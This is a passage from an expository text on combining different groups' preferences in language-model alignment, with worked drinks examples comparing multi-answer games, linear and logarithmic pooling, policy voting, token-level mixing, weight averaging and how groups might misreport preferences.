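Another option is to show each user several answers and let them choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, compare k answers with any single competing answer and count a success when the user likes at least one of the k as much as the competing answer. They prove that a success rate of k/(k + 1) is always possible and that no method can guarantee a higher rate for every population. Two answers can succeed for at least two thirds of users, four for 80% and nine for 90%.

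Drawing several answers from a Nash-trained model may not help. In the drinks example, the model always answers "coffee", so even with ten samples, 49% of users would still rather have tea. Cai and Zheng replace the two-player game with one for k + 1 players, in which each player scores when a user prefers its answer to all k of the others' answers. Repeating a popular answer then gains nothing, so players do better by serving users the others have missed. Cai and Zheng prove that if all players use the same strategy at equilibrium, k independent samples from that strategy reach the k/(k + 1) guarantee.

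When each user is shown two drinks, solving this game gives coffee a probability of 50.5% and tea 49.5%. Two samples then succeed against any single drink for at least 87.5% of users. Showing one coffee and one tea would satisfy everyone, but independent samples repeat a drink about half the time. Cai and Zheng accept these repeats because a model that chose whole sets of answers would have far more possible outputs and be harder to train.

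Training for games with more than two players is an open problem because there is no general proof that self-play converges to the equilibrium. Users also have to read all the answers, although Cai and Zheng suggest that a small additional model could pick one for each user. The developer needs to know in advance how many answers users will see, because a model trained to show four answers guarantees a success rate of only 20% when a user sees one, whereas Nash learning guarantees 50%.

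## Combining the distributions of several models

The voting rules discussed so far turn everyone's comparisons into one model. A developer could instead train a separate model for each group of people and then combine the models' answer probabilities. Suppose two groups have the rewards below, and the developer trains a model for each group from the same reference model, with β = 0.25.

| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
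|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Group one's rewards | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Group two's rewards | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Group one's model | 0.991 | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Group two's model | 0.001 | 0.993 | 0.006 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.496 | 0.501 | 0.003 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.212 | 0.783 | 0.005 |

### Two ways to pool

A linear pool is a weighted average of the models' probabilities. Sampling from it is the same as picking a group at random, with probability equal to its weight, and sampling an answer from that group's model. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) describes the linear pool as a random dictatorship.

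A logarithmic pool raises each model's probability for an answer to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to add up to 1. If the models share a reference model and β, this gives the same distribution as training one model on the weighted average of the groups' rewards:

1. Group i's model gives answer y a probability proportional to reference(y) × exp(r_i(y)/β).
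2. Raising this to the power w_i and multiplying over the groups gives reference(y)^(Σ w_i) × exp(Σ w_i r_i(y)/β).
3. The weights add up to 1, so this is reference(y) × exp(average reward/β), the usual formula for the trained distribution.

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to serve users with different priorities without retraining. In the example, the average rewards are 1 for coffee, 1.5 for tea and 0.5 for water, so the logarithmic pool favours tea, which is group two's first choice and group one's second.

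If the two groups' rewards are in the same units, the logarithmic pool does better on average (1.39 against 1.25). But group one does worse under it, with an average reward of 1.21 instead of 1.49. The difference between the pools grows as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, the logarithmic pool gives coffee a probability of only about 1%, while the linear pool still gives it one half.

### Whether reward scales can be compared

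Doubling group one's rewards to 4, 2 and 0 changes the logarithmic pool to 67% coffee and 33% tea. The linear pool hardly changes, with coffee rising from 49.6% to 50.0%, because group one's model already answered "coffee" almost every time.

The doubling doesn't necessarily mean that group one cares twice as much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the preferred drink 73% of the time when the reward difference is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 2. Group one's rewards would therefore double if its members chose that much more consistently, perhaps because they read the answers more carefully or had clearer instructions. Halving the β used to train group one's model would have the same effect on the pool as doubling its rewards.

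*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) raises the problem that any method that adds up people's rewards needs a common unit for comparing them. Without a penalty, multiplying all of someone's rewards by a positive number does not change which behaviour is best for that person, so that behaviour cannot reveal the scale of the rewards. With a penalty, the scale affects the trained probabilities, but they reveal only the ratio of reward to β, which does not give a common unit either.

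Some developers put rewards on a common scale first. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) rescales each reward to run from 0 to 1 when comparing methods. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) normalises scores within each batch of candidate texts, so that arbitrary changes of scale don't affect what the weights mean.

This solves the doubling problem, but a group's influence then depends on which answers are on the list. Suppose we add a drink that group one hates, with a reward of −2. Group one's rewards now span 4 points instead of 2, so rescaling halves its gap between coffee and tea, and the group has less influence over that choice even though the new drink isn't part of it. Giving every group the same range may be a fair way to share influence, but it treats a group with a mild preference the same as a group with a medical reason to avoid caffeine.

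### What carries over from pooling beliefs

Statisticians had studied how to combine experts' probabilities long before language models existed, and Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, reviewed the early work. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, set out the main results. Two requirements single out linear pools when there are more than two possible outcomes:

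- Eventwise independence means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that individuals give that event.
- Unanimity preservation means that if everyone has the same distribution, the pool has it too.

Independence is also attractive for preferences because it means that dividing answers into finer categories cannot change the result. Suppose both groups' models recommend water half the time, but one always specifies tap water and the other bottled. The linear pool still recommends water half the time. A logarithmic pool over the separate drinks gives both kinds of water almost no probability, because each model gives almost none to the other's choice. The same would happen if the models worded the same recommendation differently.

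Logarithmic pools satisfy a different requirement, external Bayesianity, under which the order of pooling and updating on shared information should not affect the result. For models, the equivalent of updating is further training on a reward that all groups share, or filtering the answers. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes the special case of removing options, where the ratios between the remaining options are the same whether the removal happens before or after logarithmic pooling.

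Suppose tea sells out. The logarithmic pool then gives coffee 98% whether tea is removed before or after pooling. The linear pool gives 99% coffee and 1% water if tea is removed after pooling, but 55% coffee and 45% water if it is removed from each group's model first. Removing tea after linear pooling discards nearly all the probability that group two's model contributed, so group one gets almost all the influence. A developer who wants the groups to keep equal influence should therefore apply the same filters to each model before pooling.

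Some results about pooling experts' probabilities don't apply well to preferences, because they treat each opinion as evidence. If two experts with different private information both give an event a probability of 0.9, the pooled probability should be higher than 0.9. Dietrich and List show that in this case it is appropriate to multiply the probabilities rather than take their geometric mean. But if two groups both want coffee nine times in ten, their agreement is no reason to serve it more often than that.

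Very low probabilities also mean different things in forecasts and in preferences. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which a monster is under one of three beds. One forecaster all but rules out the first bed, and another all but rules out the second. A linear pool gives the third bed just under 50%, while a logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%, which is more sensible if both forecasters know something. When the probabilities represent preferences, a near-zero probability acts as a veto in a logarithmic pool. A model may give an answer such a low probability only because its reference model rarely produced it.

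Lee and colleagues give a reason to favor logarithmic pools even for preferences. They score each member by the average log-probability that its own distribution gives to the pool's answers. A linear pool can never raise some members' scores without lowering others', but a logarithmic pool can raise every member's score if there are at least three outcomes. For example, suppose one model gives coffee 0.300, tea 0.699 and water 0.001, and another swaps the figures for coffee and water. The logarithmic pool gives tea 95%, and both models' scores rise from −0.62 on their own answers to −0.53 on the pool's. With the linear pool, they fall to −1.47. However, the log-probabilities of preference-trained models also reflect the reference model's tendencies, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that people like the answers more.

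Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified procedurally, as a fair representation of individuals, but not epistemically. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, likewise find that no single rule suits every purpose. These findings favour the linear pool for matters of taste, where fairness is the main concern. A pooled distribution can also give each group part of the probability, whereas a ranking has to put one answer first. In *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, Dietrich and List show that independence and consensus requirements that lead to linear pooling for probabilities lead to dictatorship for preference rankings.

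### Voting over policies

Alamdari and colleagues apply voting rules to policies, which lets them avoid comparing people's rewards. A policy gives a probability to each action in each situation. To measure how highly someone ranks a policy, they calculate the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. Doubling the person's rewards does not change this share.

There are infinitely many policies, so the share is a fraction of a volume. If we describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, the possible policies fill a solid shape. For one prompt and three drinks, the shape is a triangle with a drink at each corner, and every point in it is a lottery over the drinks. Two of their rules give these results for our groups:

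| | Coffee | Tea | Lotteries group one likes less | Lotteries group two likes less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-quantile | 33% | 67% | 78% | 78% |
| Volume Borda | 20% | 80% | 68% | 92% |

The max-quantile rule maximises the lowest share, and volume Borda maximises the total. The Borda result is close to the logarithmic pool's 21% coffee only by coincidence, because the two rules do not use the reference model and the pool depends on β.

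The paper proves that, however many people there are, some policy gives everyone a share of at least 1/e (about 37%). For three answers, the guarantee is 44%. Not all voting rules are practical here, because finding the policy that is ideal for the most people is computationally hard, even approximately.

The researchers tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, each of five people cared about a different warehouse. Maximising the sum of rewards almost ignored one person and gave a Gini index (a measure of inequality, where 0 is perfect equality) of 0.44, compared with 0.02 for both max-quantile and Borda. They had given people randomly different reward scales, so a rule that adds rewards was likely to do badly. The test shows how much damage these differences can do, but it doesn't measure how often real scales differ that much.

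Applying this to a language model would be difficult. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, situations and actions requires better algorithms. Using volume is also a problem because almost all possible distributions over texts produce gibberish. Everyone would prefer any readable model to nearly all of them, so the shares would barely distinguish good models from mediocre ones. Sorting answers into a few kinds would help, but the result depends on how they are sorted. For example, counting tap water and bottled water separately raises tea's max-quantile probability from 67% to 72%.

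### Mixing whole answers and mixing tokens

A linear pool over whole answers is easy to sample from, because the software picks one model at random and uses it to generate the entire answer. Averaging the models' probabilities at every token gives a different distribution. Suppose one model always answers "iced tea" and the other "hot coffee", but the first would still continue "hot" with "tea", and the second would still continue "iced" with "coffee". Token-by-token averaging then produces "iced tea", "iced coffee", "hot tea" and "hot coffee" equally often, so half the answers are ones that neither model would give.

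Logarithmic pooling is harder over whole answers than over single tokens, because rescaling then requires a sum over all possible texts. Developers usually average the models' logits at each token, which *LAPO* (2026) relates to a rescaled geometric mean of the probabilities. Shi and colleagues average the logits this way and then pick the highest-scoring token. They acknowledge that working token by token may make the answers worse.

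Two models might both answer "hot coffee" half the time and start with "iced" the other half. The first model follows "iced" with "tea" 99% of the time and "coffee" 1% of the time, and the second does the reverse. The logarithmic pool over whole answers gives "hot coffee" 83%, because it is the only answer to which both models give a high probability. Pooling token by token gives it only 50%, because both models start with "iced" half the time and the difference in their next-word probabilities doesn't lower the pooled probability of "iced".

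Chan, Liu and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 (*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2026). They combined its distributions for the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", hoping to get physicists who also wrote books. Multiplying the distributions token by token gave too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan", compared with multiplying the probabilities of whole answers. They then scored 200 completions with a prompt that asked for a favourite physicist and author. These scores correlated at 0.958 with the whole-answer product and 0.090 with the token-by-token product.

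Their method generates several partial texts at once, repeatedly dropping those that look unlikely under the whole-answer pool and copying the promising ones. The output approaches the correct distribution as the number of texts grows. In tests on mathematics, database queries and other tasks, products of two models or two prompts usually beat the better of the pair. A linear pool over whole answers cannot beat its best member, because its expected accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies. These results are good evidence for logarithmic pools on questions with correct answers, but little evidence about how to divide answers between groups with different tastes.

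### Averaging the models' weights

A method called rewarded soups takes less computation because it averages the models' parameters, so only one model has to run. The models must have the same architecture and starting point. If they differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters is the same as averaging their logits. Shi and colleagues prove that, in general, the best model for a weighted reward need not be among the averages. They point out that reversing the signs of two matrices in an attention layer can leave a model's output unchanged but ruin its average with another model. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that if the separate models differ too much, the merged one can do poorly on every objective.

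In Shi and colleagues' experiments, mixing logits gave 12.8% more overall reward than averaging parameters when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour had equal weight. Retraining a model on the combined reward balanced harmlessness and humour better, but it needs a new training run for each set of weights. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that mixing separate updates for helpfulness and verbosity generally gave a smoother range of trade-offs than DPO on mixed data, which produces one fixed compromise per run.

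Kong and colleagues compared these approaches on three tasks using Llama 2 7B. Their own method combines the models differently in each layer and for each prompt. On all three tasks, it gave the highest average reward of the methods that avoid retraining, though retraining scored higher on the chat task. They also tested a request for help hacking a computer network. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model gave advice on attacking the network, and with all the weight on safety, it refused without explanation. With equal weights, it refused but suggested legitimate resources on network security. A linear pool of the two extremes would have given the attack advice half the time, so picking a group at random is a poor rule when one group's preferred answer can harm others.

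These experiments combined objectives such as helpfulness and safety, not models trained on different groups of people. Groups may disagree about what is helpful, and a compromise between their models could be harder to find.

### Choosing weights and exaggerating preferences

In a linear pool, a group's weight is the share of answers that come from its model, so a natural choice is the group's share of the population. In a logarithmic pool, the weights set how much of one group's reward makes up for a loss in another's, and small changes can have large effects. In the drinks example, raising group one's weight from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the probability of coffee from 21% to 75%. When models are merged, the right weights are even less obvious. Kong and colleagues found that using a user's priorities directly as merging weights lost up to 24.7% of the attainable reward.

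*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* shows how to learn good weights for combining forecasts by measuring how well each expert predicts events. No later event can show whether preferring coffee to tea was correct, so someone has to choose the weights for preferences on other grounds.

Groups can also try to gain influence by misreporting their preferences. The table shows coffee's probability when group one reports its true rewards, reports double those rewards, or claims to like tea no more than water. Group two reports honestly in all three cases.

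| | Honest (2, 1, 0) | Doubled (4, 2, 0) | Tea lowered (2, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.496 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.212 | 0.666 | 0.657 |
| Max-quantile | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.414 |
| Volume Borda | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.333 |

Rescaling rewards to a common range would cancel the doubling but not the lie about tea, because that lie doesn't change the range. Group one can also gain from the lie under volume-based voting, though it gains less. The linear pool is the most resistant to misreporting because a group's report has no effect when the other group's model answers. If both groups double their rewards in the logarithmic pool, this has the same effect as halving β, and coffee falls to 3.5%, which leaves group one worse off than if everyone had been honest.

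Alamdari and colleagues expect that no reasonable rule for combining policies can fully prevent such lies, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows for ordinary voting. They think manipulation would be difficult in practice if a system learned rewards from people's behaviour. Labelers' comparisons seem easier to manipulate. If members of group one agreed to always pick coffee, they would raise coffee's fitted reward without knowing anything about the training method. Karmakar and colleagues report that combining scores through pairwise comparisons limits how far a corrupted reward can shift the result, whereas picking the highest-scoring candidate does not.

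If a linear pool gives every group equal weight, a group could double its influence by splitting in two. Weighting groups by their number of members prevents this, but the developer then has to verify who belongs to each group.
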